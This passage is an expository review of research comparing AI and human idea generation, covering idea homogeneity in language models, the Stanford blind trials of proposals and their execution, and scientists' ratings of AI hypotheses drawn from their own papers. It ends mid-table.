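Deng and colleagues also avoided relying on embeddings, because their similarity scores can reflect wording rather than meaning. Two people's suggestions about eating fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. The researchers instead had a language model sort each idea by fitness goal, psychological need and type of product, which allows 810 combinations. A portable dumbbell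 set for holidays, for example, combines strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The people's 990 ideas covered 208 of the combinations, and GPT-4o's ideas covered 89.

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to how knowledge is divided. Each person knows a small and distinctive part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer start from different places. A language model merges many people's writing into one distribution, and later training on pooled human ratings narrows it further, so every session starts from much the same place. To test this, they looked only at first ideas. Ten people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten sessions of GPT-4o and 4.2 for ten of GPT-5.6, a newer reasoning model. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, so GPT-5.6 began nearly every session in almost the same way.

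The other cause is fixation, the tendency of early ideas to constrain later ones. Each token a model generates depends on the ones before it, so if its first idea includes progress tracking, later ideas are more likely to include it too. But people also fixate. Over ten ideas, people and GPT-4o both added about 1.02 new categories per idea, out of a possible three, so the gap between them comes mainly from their first ideas.

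Deng and colleagues tried a remedy for each cause. To vary the starting points, they gave every session a different persona drawn at random from a public collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. With GPT-4o, these ordinary personas worked better than personas of 99 famous fitness entrepreneurs, perhaps because texts often mention the entrepreneurs together. However, the personas increased fixation. To reduce fixation, the researchers asked the model to list ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then write up the ideas. The table shows how many combinations each pool of up to 990 ideas covered, compared with 208 for the people's ideas.

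| Prompting method | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Revised titles | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Personas and revised titles | 264 | 263 | 274 |

With both methods, all three models produced more varied pools than the people did. Making GPT-4o's token choices more random helped much less, raising its total only from 89 to 97. So a model can produce more varied output than it does by default.

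The comparison with people is somewhat uneven. The revision procedure produced all ten ideas at once, while the other conditions produced them one at a time. When Deng and colleagues removed that difference, the procedure's added benefit over personas alone shrank. People gained nothing from a similar procedure, but they had to make each idea different from its first version rather than make the ten ideas different from one another. The personas also add variety that someone else had to supply. The count measures only the range of the ideas, not their quality, so a wider pool might contain more poor ones.

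Other experiments suggest that the prompt has to vary between sessions to make the ideas more varied. *IDEAFix* (2026) finds that prompts can make single ideas more novel while the ideas as a group remain similar. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Repeating one instruction in every session may shift all the sessions toward the same new ideas, whereas using 99 different personas shifts them toward different ones.

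Some worry that thousands of scientists will put similar questions to the same few models and get similar ideas back. A Stanford trial found many duplicates when a model generated research ideas in bulk, although reasoning models produced a wider range of ideas in a later study of scientists' own papers. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million research papers that found AI tools made individual scientists more productive but narrowed the range of topics scientists studied collectively.

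### LiveIdeaBench and scientific ideas

LiveIdeaBench adapts the psychological tests to science. In *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 41 models one scientific keyword at a time, using 1,180 keywords from 22 fields, and asked for research ideas. A single keyword, like the pen in the alternate uses task, leaves the model to find its own connections, whereas most tests of AI for science supply a summary or a whole paper, which may already point towards the answer.

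Other language models, sampled from a panel of ten leading ones, scored each idea for originality, feasibility and clarity. Another judge scored fluency by checking how much a model's ideas for the same keyword differed. The fifth score, flexibility, is the 30th percentile of the averages across the other four. In the alternate uses task, flexibility is the number of categories a person's answers cover, but here a model gets a high score by rarely doing badly. A model that gave competent variations on one theme for every keyword could therefore score well.

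Scores on general tests predicted the results poorly. QwQ-32B-preview, a fairly small open model, did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode despite scoring much lower on those tests. Ruan and colleagues conclude that generating ideas may need different training from solving problems. But the results could also look like this if the judges were rewarding a writing style that the smaller model happened to share. The benchmark also ranks models only against one another, with no scientists as a baseline. Because fluency is scored separately for each model, the scores can't show whether all 41 models are proposing the same ideas.

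### Whether the scores predict scientific achievement

Even for people, researchers disagree about how well these tests predict creative achievement. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls divergent thinking a reliable indicator of real-world achievement, but Ruan and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Mathias Benedek showing that it explains only limited variation in creative achievement. The Divergent Association Task correlates with other creativity tests, but this shows only that the tests agree with each other. According to *Development and validation of the creative personality and thinking styles scale*, its correlation with how creative people consider themselves is just 0.23, which means the two measures share about 5% of their variation (0.23 squared).

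Intelligence tests are a useful comparison because they predict creative achievement only weakly. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, combined 30 studies and found a correlation of 0.16, which means test scores explain less than 3% of the variation in achievement. The correlation was higher for science than for the arts. A test with such a weak link can help predict the average of a large group, but it is almost no help in predicting whether a particular person will make a discovery.

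*Creativity in the Advertisement Domain* examines the parts of a divergent thinking test separately. Among advertising professionals, achievement correlated at 0.35 with the number of ideas a person produced, but had practically no correlation with the originality of those ideas. Advertising is not science, but the result matters for AI because the number of ideas is the easiest part for a machine to increase. A person who lists many uses for a pen in six minutes may also be energetic, knowledgeable and persistent at work, and those qualities could explain the correlation. A model can list a thousand uses on request, so a long list from a model is not evidence of persistence or judgment.

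The same problem affects the other scores. A correlation found in people depends on how human abilities go together, which differs from how they go together in language models. A model can have an enormous vocabulary and still repeat the same first idea in every session. Its training data may also include descriptions of the test and how psychologists score it. To establish a link for models, researchers would have to test many of them and check whether those with higher scores went on to produce more confirmed results.

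The limited evidence suggests that the link may not hold. GPT-5.6 is much better than GPT-4o at solving hard problems, yet with an ordinary prompt it produced less varied product ideas. Nakajima and colleagues also found less novelty in the more advanced model families, which are the most likely to help with research.

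## Blind trials of research ideas from AI and from experts

Blind review of research proposals compares AI with scientists more directly than a general creativity test does. Scientists and a model write proposals on the same topics, and other scientists review them without knowing who wrote which. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran such a trial at Stanford University with 104 researchers, and the reviewers rated the AI proposals as more novel. The team then recruited people to carry out some of the proposals. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, reported that the AI's lead disappeared once reviewers saw the results.

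The execution trial reused ideas from the proposal trial, so the two are parts of one programme. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that is now far behind the best models.

### How the Stanford team collected the ideas

All the proposals were about prompting, or getting better answers from a language model by changing the request rather than retraining the model. Such ideas take few resources to test, and a few have become widely used concepts. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

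Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing. Most were doctoral students, and on average they had published 12 papers. Each chose one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy, social bias or programming, and had ten days to write one proposal. They spent an average of 5.5 hours on it and received $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best proposals.

The AI proposals came from a program that used Claude in five steps:

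1. Claude searched a database for up to 120 papers on the topic and scored them for relevance and interest.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Each request included six example ideas, summaries of ten of the better papers, and the titles of its earlier ideas with an instruction not to repeat them.
3. The program removed any idea whose embedding similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8.
4. Claude wrote up proposals on the same template that the researchers used.
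5. It compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds, as in a Swiss chess tournament, where winners meet others with similar scores. In a check on real conference submissions, Claude picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time.

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic, or 5%, remained after duplicates were removed. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, so a longer run would have added very little. By the earlier formula for the best of several ideas, the best of 4,000 independent ideas should be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 200 about 2.7. The 5% may be too low, because different ideas on one subject can have fairly high similarity scores, as the metaphors about time did. The program also compared each idea with every earlier one, so a false match became more likely as the pool grew. Si and colleagues chose the threshold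 of 0.8 after reading sample pairs, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The reviewers saw three sets of 49 proposals. One came from the researchers, one contained the AI proposals that Claude ranked highest, and one contained AI proposals that Si picked by hand. Only 17 proposals were in both AI sets.

Two controls were meant to ensure that the reviewers judged only the ideas. Each AI set included a proposal on every topic that a researcher chose, so a preference for certain topics could not favour either side. A language model also rewrote every proposal in one style, and Si checked that the researchers' proposals kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI and human proposals apart were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still longer, at about 1,190 words compared with 900, which may have made them look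 more thorough.

### What reviewers thought of the proposals

The 79 reviewers spent about half an hour on each review and scored the proposals from 1 to 10. The table gives the average over all reviews.

| | Researchers | AI, ranked by Claude | AI, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
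| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The 0.80-point lead in novelty is a little under half the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI proposal would get a higher average novelty score than a randomly chosen human one about two times in three.

The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance in every analysis that Si and colleagues report. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) leaves out this qualification and describes the AI ideas as less feasible, while *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) correctly reports no significant difference. The reviewers' overall scores were also much more closely correlated with their ratings for novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85) than with those for feasibility (0.10).

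The trial also provides weak evidence that AI's advantage in novelty extends beyond the average idea to the best ones. The highest average novelty score for any proposal was 8.33 in the Claude-ranked AI set and 7.00 in the researchers' set, and the AI scores were slightly more spread out. The evidence is weak because each proposal had only two to four reviews, so a very high score may just reflect generous reviewers.

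The reviewers often disagreed. To measure this, Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers of each proposal into two halves and checked whether both halves placed it in the top or the bottom quarter. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 71.9% for 2024 submissions about language models to ICLR, another conference. Conference reviewers have the advantage of seeing results.

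Random disagreement among reviewers makes it hard to identify the best proposal, but it doesn't by itself give one side a higher average score. A shared bias could. The AI proposals had titles such as "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" and "Differential Confidence Mapping", while one of the researchers' proposals was called "Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge". An invented term may make a familiar method look new, and rewriting the proposals in a common style would not remove the term. Reviewers with half an hour may also miss that a proposal closely follows an existing paper.

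The researchers submitted roughly their typical ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in about the top 43% of those they had worked on. The Claude-ranked set, by contrast, was the top few percent of about 1,400 distinct AI ideas across the seven topics, although this selection may not have helped much, since Claude's rankings barely agreed with the reviewers' scores. The trial therefore shows that an AI system could write proposals that looked more novel than the ordinary ideas of mostly junior experts, but it did not test the AI against ideas those experts would choose to spend a year on.

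### Carrying out the ideas

For the execution trial, Si and colleagues signed up 66 researchers, of whom 43 finished, carrying out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Each researcher named the topics they preferred and received a random idea from those topics, without being told whether a person or an AI had thought of it. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a paper of at least four pages. They could not change the proposed method, but they could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, and made about three such changes per project for both kinds of idea. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects.

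The main analysis compares each idea's score before and after execution. The average novelty of the AI ideas fell from 5.778 to 4.729, a change of −1.049. The average novelty of the human ideas went from 4.912 to 4.903, which Si and colleagues report as −0.010 because they rounded after subtracting. The difference between the changes is

(−0.010) − (−1.049) = 1.039

so the AI ideas lost about one point more than the human ideas did. Comparing an idea with itself removes much of the variation in how good the ideas were at the start. If reviewers are stricter about papers than about proposals, that should lower both groups' scores and cancel out too. The other measures showed larger differences:

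| | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 1.35 |

Luck may explain part of this. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out began with an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, while the full AI sets averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The 19 human ideas began at 4.83, below the average of 5.10 for all 49. When scores are noisy, unusually high or low ones tend to move closer to the average on a second review, even if the ideas haven't changed. If the gaps from the full sets were entirely luck, they would account for up to 0.8 of the 1.83 points in effectiveness, but only about 0.1 of the 1.04 points in novelty, because the novelty scores of the ideas that people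 carried out began close to the average of their sets.

People also spent longer carrying out the human ideas, averaging 113 hours compared with 94 for the AI ideas. Less work could have produced weaker papers, or the AI ideas may have needed less work. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so careless execution is unlikely to be the main cause.

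### Did the human ideas finish ahead?

After execution, the human ideas scored higher on average than the AI ideas on every measure, with overall scores of 3.97 and 3.41. Whether this lead is statistically significant depends on whether each review or each idea counts as one data point. Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the two groups were really equal, is below 0.05. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews, the human lead was significant for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score (p = 0.01 for each), but not for novelty. When they averaged the reviews of each idea and counted the 43 ideas, no difference was significant (p = 0.175 for the overall score).

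Suppose a trial had one human idea and one AI idea, and 100 people reviewed each. The average scores would be very precise, and a test on the 200 reviews could easily find a significant difference. But that would show only that one idea was better than the other, and almost nothing about human and AI ideas in general, because the trial sampled only one of each.

Reviews of the same project are not independent, because the reviewers all read the same paper, by the same person, about the same idea. If N reviews come in groups of m and the correlation between reviews in a group is ρ, they carry about as much information as

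N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent reviews. The execution trial had 181 reviews and about 4.2 per project. If reviewers of the same project had nothing in common (ρ = 0), the reviews would count as 181. If they always agreed (ρ = 1), they would count as 43. With an invented but plausible ρ of 0.3 they would count as about 92, and the uncertainty in the averages would be 40% larger than a test on 181 independent reviews assumes.

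Counting ideas rather than reviews is therefore the right choice for a claim about AI and human ideas in general. The test on reviews was also more likely to give a significant result because it was one-sided and could detect only lower AI scores, while the test on ideas could detect a difference in either direction. A one-sided test on ideas would roughly halve the p-value, from 0.175 to about 0.09, which is still not significant. Averaging by idea isn't perfect either, since each reviewer scored several projects and a harsh reviewer would lower several averages at once. A statistical model that accounts for differences among both ideas and reviewers would be better. Si and colleagues fitted models of that general kind in the proposal trial and say that the results supported their conclusions.

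*ResearchStudio-Idea* states that the AI ideas scored significantly lower than the human ideas after execution, but this is true only if each review is treated as a separate data point. The non-significant result from 43 projects does not show that the two groups are equal, because the trial was too small to detect a moderate human lead reliably.

Two other findings remain significant when each idea counts as one data point. In the proposal trial, the AI ideas were still rated significantly more novel (5.62 against 4.86, p = 0.03), though their lead in excitement was no longer significant. In the execution trial, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but not that the human ideas overtook them.

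### What reviewers noticed only after the experiments

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would deserve acceptance at any conference if its experiments succeeded, but that their success was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", was little better than just asking the model to show empathy.

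Reviewers who saw the results also criticized weaknesses that could have been spotted in the proposals but were almost never mentioned in reviews of them. They complained that one AI project did not use the same measures as earlier work, that another compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, and that a third needed a lot of computing. They also asked for more analysis of why a method had produced its results, and doubted whether some methods would work elsewhere.

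Some AI proposals also called for more work than anyone could do in three months. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" planned to have native speakers and cultural experts rate the model's answers, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The person who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings. Six of the 24 projects based on AI ideas dropped a planned human evaluation in this way, compared with none of the 19 based on human ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI scores still fell significantly more than the human scores.

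Poor results do not make a method less new, so the drop in novelty scores needs a different explanation. Perhaps reviewers imagined something original where a proposal was vague, and the finished version looked more ordinary. Reviewers of the AI proposals had often complained of missing details, such as how to combine the parts of a method. Or novelty scores may partly reflect general enthusiasm, which fades when a method fails.

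In most cases, scores before execution correlated only weakly with scores afterwards. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the more exciting AI proposals tended to become less exciting papers. This casts doubt on any comparison that scores only proposals, including most of the trials that followed. The execution trial ended with reviews of short papers, so it measured results but not whether anyone later reused the methods. Several participants developed their projects into papers for submission.

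The scores of human and AI ideas also overlap considerably, which the averages don't show. Si and colleagues published eight randomly chosen projects in full. The three human ideas scored 5.3, 4.0 and 3.0 overall, and the five AI ideas scored 5.0, 4.8, 4.5, 4.0 and 2.3.

### Researchers, a language model, and both together

Scientists can also combine a language model's ideas with their own. Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested this in a small trial on eye disease (*Can large language models help young researchers develop new clinical research ideas?*, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026). They compared ideas from three researchers, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all from 2024), and researchers who first wrote their own ideas and then improved them with a model of their choice.

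Each group proposed 35 ideas in total, some on a given topic, some after reading a scientific paper and some in a group discussion. Fifteen eye specialists scored the ideas without knowing their source. The average overall score out of 10 was 5.7 for the researchers, 5.9 for the models and 6.7 for the researchers with a model. The models and the unaided researchers did not differ significantly, but the researchers with a model scored higher than those without one (p < 0.0001). The specialists were also poor at guessing which group an idea came from (kappa = 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

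Help from a model raised researchers' scores only when they worked alone. In those two tasks, the average rose from 4.5 to 6.2 and from 6.4 to 7.2. In the group discussions, researchers scored 6.6 with or without a model, and the models scored 6.3. Talking to colleagues may provide much the same help as a model, although each group produced only five ideas in discussion.

The ideas that scored highest for novelty, impact and relevance all came from researchers using a model. The most feasible idea came from an unaided researcher, and the most complete came from a model alone. The models also produced overlapping ideas. After reading a paper about an AI system for diabetic eye disease, for example, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each suggested studying the system's cost-effectiveness.

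The very small p-value makes the benefit look more certain than it is. All the unaided ideas came from three people, so a different three might have done much better or worse, and collecting more ideas or ratings would not solve that. The Stanford reviews had the same problem, but with ideas instead of researchers. The ideas produced with a model were also second drafts, and the trial had no group of researchers who revised their ideas without a model, so some of the improvement could come from revision alone. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the trial cannot show whether the higher scores would last.

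### Newer models and other fields

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated either Stanford trial at full scale with a newer model or in another field. Several similar comparisons exist, but they are smaller or designed differently.

AI proposals have improved a great deal. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists make more than 6,000 blind comparisons between pairs of AI proposals, then converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. For overall quality, GPT-5.1 was rated 1,294 and GPT-4o 830, so GPT-5.1's proposals should win about 94% of comparisons between the two, counting ties as half a win. For novelty alone, the figure is about 87%. GPT-5.1 was also well ahead in small pilots in biology and physics, with four experts each.

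However, Chen and colleagues included no human proposals, so we can't tell from the ratings how either model compares with researchers. Reviewers also tended to rate more specific proposals higher overall, and the low-ranked models often wrote something closer to a summary than a full plan. More detail should address one of the main complaints about Claude's proposals in 2024. But nobody ran the proposed experiments for these comparisons, so we don't know whether the newer models' ideas would hold up any better when tested.

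The closest study to a repeat with a recent model is part of a larger survey of research group leaders. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) asked seven experienced doctoral students to write ideas for six group leaders in fields related to physics. For each idea, the students and GPT-5.2 were given the same papers by the group leader and a possible collaborator, and the same two scientific concepts to work from. The group leaders rated how interesting each idea was from 1 to 5, without knowing where it came from.

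| Source | Ideas | Average interest | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 148 | 2.47 | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 2.50 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 160 | 2.58 | 33% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The true difference between GPT-5.2 and the students could plausibly range from 0.2 points in the students' favour to 0.4 in the model's, based on the published standard errors. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because the ideas came from only seven students and the ratings from only six group leaders. The students also had ten minutes per idea and no internet access, while the model could draw on what it had learned in training. Gu and Krenn describe the comparison as a sanity check.

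These group leaders found GPT-5.2's ideas barely more interesting than GPT-4's, but Chen and colleagues measured a large improvement between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The results don't contradict each other, because the fields and questions differed. One explanation is that newer models write much better proposals without producing much more interesting ideas.

Another physics trial, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), tested only planning. For each of eight projects that experts had thought of, it collected four one-page plans, one from a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher in the area and three from mid-2025 models. Four senior reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. The human plan was better in five of the eight projects, but some human plans were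 weak, including one that scored 2.4. The blinding was imperfect, since reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Because people supplied every idea, the trial didn't test whether the models would have thought of the projects.

In a trial with a tougher human baseline, experts instead favored the human ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared GPT-5.5's research questions with those of computer science papers among the most cited tenth in their subfields. It used language models to work out each paper's research question, then gave GPT-5.5 the earlier work that the paper had built on and asked for five questions. For 50 cases, two experts judged blind whether the paper's question or the best of the model's five was less obvious. One expert preferred the paper's question in 78%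 of cases and the model's in 14%. The other preferred the paper's in 56% and the model's in 38%. They thought many of the model's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the earlier papers.

This seems to contradict the Stanford result, in which an older model's proposals looked more novel than the researchers' own. The choice of baseline probably explains much of the difference. The Stanford researchers mostly came up with an idea on request, whereas the questions in this comparison had already led to successful papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues also derived those questions from the finished papers, which may have made the questions sharper than they were when the research began. Experts may also have recognised some of the better-known work. The two experts agreed in only 60% of cases, so the size of the human lead is uncertain.

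## Scientists' ratings of AI hypotheses based on their own papers

The blind trials mostly used small panels, often of computer scientists, who reviewed ideas about other people's problems. Bao, Wu and colleagues at the University of Chicago instead had thousands of scientists rate AI hypotheses about questions the scientists had just studied themselves (*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 2026).

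### From a paper to a question

The team collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2024 onwards. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. The team left out the preprint site arXiv because most of its papers are in computing and mathematics, where researchers often don't test hypotheses, and because AI developers commonly train on its text.

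OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini extracted the hypotheses stated in each paper. It then used the introduction and any review of earlier work to write a short factual context ending in a puzzle, the question the paper set out to answer. In one example, the context describes lenders that make loans to groups in which every member is liable if one defaults. The puzzle is why borrowers repay these loans more often than similar borrowers repay individual loans. The human hypothesis is that group members monitor and pressure one another.

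To make sure the puzzles didn't reveal the authors' answers, Bao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rephrase 1,000 human hypotheses in 20 ways each. They found that 95% of the rephrasings had an embedding similarity of at least 0.82 to the original, so they discarded any context or puzzle with a sentence that similar to the hypothesis. Only 0.3% of the authors who checked the contexts and puzzles called them hallucinations.

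The screen catches puzzles that restate the hypothesis, but not those that hint at it. One of the good puzzles in o3-mini's instructions is how androgen levels influence the development of gastric diseases. The matching hypothesis is that androgen levels fall with age and so stop restraining certain immune cells in the stomach. Someone first had to suspect that androgens mattered, and the puzzle already includes that idea. The study therefore tests how well models answer a question that a scientist has already found.

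The papers may also have leaked to the AI systems through training data. The team compared 8,000 of the papers with a sample of Dolma, an open collection of training text, and found only four matching paragraphs, all of them coincidental. But the sample contained 10 billion of Dolma's roughly three trillion tokens, so the check covered only about 0.3% of one collection. Two of the AI systems could also search the web, where the preprints were available.

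Twenty-six models proposed hypotheses from the context and puzzle alone. Nineteen were chat models, which answer without reasoning at length first, five were reasoning models and two were "deep research" agents. Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, with at least two from chat models and at least two from the other systems. The authors scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, then rated how likely they would be to study it for a new paper.

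Of the 112,101 scientists who received an invitation, 6,749 took part. After the team removed careless and incomplete responses, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained.

### Chat models cluster and reasoning models spread out

For a given paper, the chat models' hypotheses were more alike than those of any other group. The reasoning models' hypotheses differed more from one another, from the chat models' and from the authors' own. Models from the same company produced hypotheses no more alike than models from different companies did.

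The finding about chat models fits the earlier work on homogeneity. The finding about reasoning models seems to conflict with the similarity of GPT-5.6's first ideas in Deng and colleagues' product task, but Deng and colleagues compared repeated sessions of a single model, while Bao and colleagues compared different models answering the same question. Each reasoning model could repeat its own answer across sessions and still differ from the others.

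Bao and colleagues also measured how wide an area each group's ideas covered, after compressing the embeddings to two or three dimensions. The compression methods were designed for drawing maps and distort distances. With two of these methods, the reasoning models' ideas covered a wider area than the chat models' ideas, but the team could not firmly conclude whether they covered a wider or narrower area than the scientists' ideas.

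Newer models' hypotheses may still cluster. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report that 12 frontier models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two areas of natural science, even when the question was open-ended. Like Deng and colleagues, they suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible.

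### The missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis states that something has no effect, that two groups do not differ, or that two things are unrelated. Researchers routinely set one up in a statistical test to reject it, but they can also propose one because they expect it to be true. For the group loans, a null hypothesis might be that shared liability makes no difference to repayment, and that more reliable borrowers simply choose group loans.

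Researchers need such hypotheses to find out which accepted effects in their field are not real. If nobody proposes that an effect is absent, people may keep building on it for years. Publishing the results matters too, and Springer Nature's *The state of null results* warns that researchers waste time when null findings go unpublished.

Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses in their papers, but all 26 models, including the agents that could search the web, did so even less often, and the differences were statistically significant. Bao and colleagues counted the null hypotheses with a program trained on 2,000 examples, which sorted examples of the same kind with 99.5% accuracy.

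They trace the gap to the published record. Scientists tend not to publish failed studies, so models learn from text that mostly reports effects. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that fewer than 2% of those that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. Records of failed experiments can be valuable training data. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 chemistry experiment in which a model trained partly on a laboratory's unpublished failed reactions was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

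The prompt could also explain part of the gap. It specified "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, and "publishable" would lead a model that has learned what journals publish to avoid null claims. Many puzzles also presuppose an effect. For example, a model asked why group loans have higher repayment rates is unlikely to answer that the groups make no difference. The authors faced neither constraint, and since they wrote their papers after seeing the data, they may have written some of their null hypotheses to fit null results.

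Models can write null hypotheses on request, though they rarely did so unprompted. o3-mini wrote the null hypotheses that made up half of the sorting program's training examples, and two people who checked 100 of them agreed that all were correct. Better prompts made product ideas more varied, and asking models to consider that the effect might not exist could plausibly help here too, but Bao and colleagues did not report testing such a prompt. Their title's claim that AI "lacks the imagination" to negate therefore goes further than their evidence.

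### What scientists were willing to pursue

Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's ratings with that scientist's own average, so that habitually harsh or generous raters would not distort the results. Scientists' willingness to study a hypothesis depended most on how probable they thought it was. It rose by 0.31 points for each extra point of probability, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis rated one point less probable therefore had to be rated about two and a half points more novel to be equally attractive.

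Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. The table shows how the ratings differed when the embedding similarity between an AI hypothesis and the scientist's own was 0.2 higher.

| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Probability of being true | +0.68 |
| Feasibility | +0.46 |
| Novelty | −0.63 |
| Willingness to study it, with the other ratings held equal | +0.26 |

The last row excludes the indirect effect of similarity through the other three ratings. Including it brings the total effect to about 0.45 points, so the gain in apparent probability easily outweighed the loss in novelty.

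Scientists' preference for AI hypotheses similar to their own, which Bao and colleagues treat as a bias, could also be sound judgment. The scientists had already tested their own hypotheses, and many had presumably found support for them. An AI hypothesis close to a confirmed one is more likely to be true. It may also suit their laboratory's existing equipment and skills. The ratings don't show whether scientists preferred similar ideas for these reasons or because they were fond of their own.

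In either case, a test based on experts' willingness to adopt ideas will favour modest extensions of their existing work. The more a hypothesis departs from accepted thinking, the less probable it will usually seem, which lowers its rating more than its novelty raises it. Such a test could rank a model that proposes safe variations above one that occasionally proposes something like Kekulé's ring. Training models on this kind of approval would push them further towards safe proposals.

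The result of a comparison between AI and human researchers could also depend on what raters are asked. In the Stanford trial, reviewers' overall scores correlated closely with novelty and excitement but barely with feasibility. Those reviewers were judging proposals that someone else would carry out, whereas the Chicago scientists were considering how to spend their own time. People may reasonably admire a risky idea and still decline to work on it. It is therefore safer to report novelty and probability separately than to combine them.

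The results also depend on which experts do the rating. Scientists with more citations were less willing to adopt AI hypotheses, although they did not rate the hypotheses lower for quality. Senior social scientists were the most reluctant. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) surveyed scientists in two waves and report in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* that the same person's ratings can change between the two.

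### Automated judges and a model trained on the ratings

Bao and colleagues had enough ratings to check how well LLM judges, language models that score ideas in place of human reviewers, reproduce scientists' opinions. They gave three models the same instructions as the scientists. No correlation with the scientists' scores exceeded 0.35 on any dimension, so the judges' scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation. The judges scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle of the scale. Giving them a scientist's own hypotheses as a guide to that person's views usually helped a little.

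The team then looked at pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had scored differently, and counted how often each automated method ranked them in the same order as the scientist. Random guessing would match half the time. Several simple measures of novelty, including ones based on shared phrases and embedding distance, did little better.

They also trained a reward model, which assigns a score to a text so as to match people's preferences. They started from a version of Qwen with 14 billion weights. If hypotheses A and B receive rewards r(A) and r(B), the model's predicted probability that the scientist prefers A is

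P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, for example, give a probability of 69%. Training adjusts the weights so that the preferred hypothesis receives a higher reward. The required difference in rewards can be larger when the scientist's two ratings were further apart. The table shows how often the methods agreed with the scientists.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
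|---|---|---|---|
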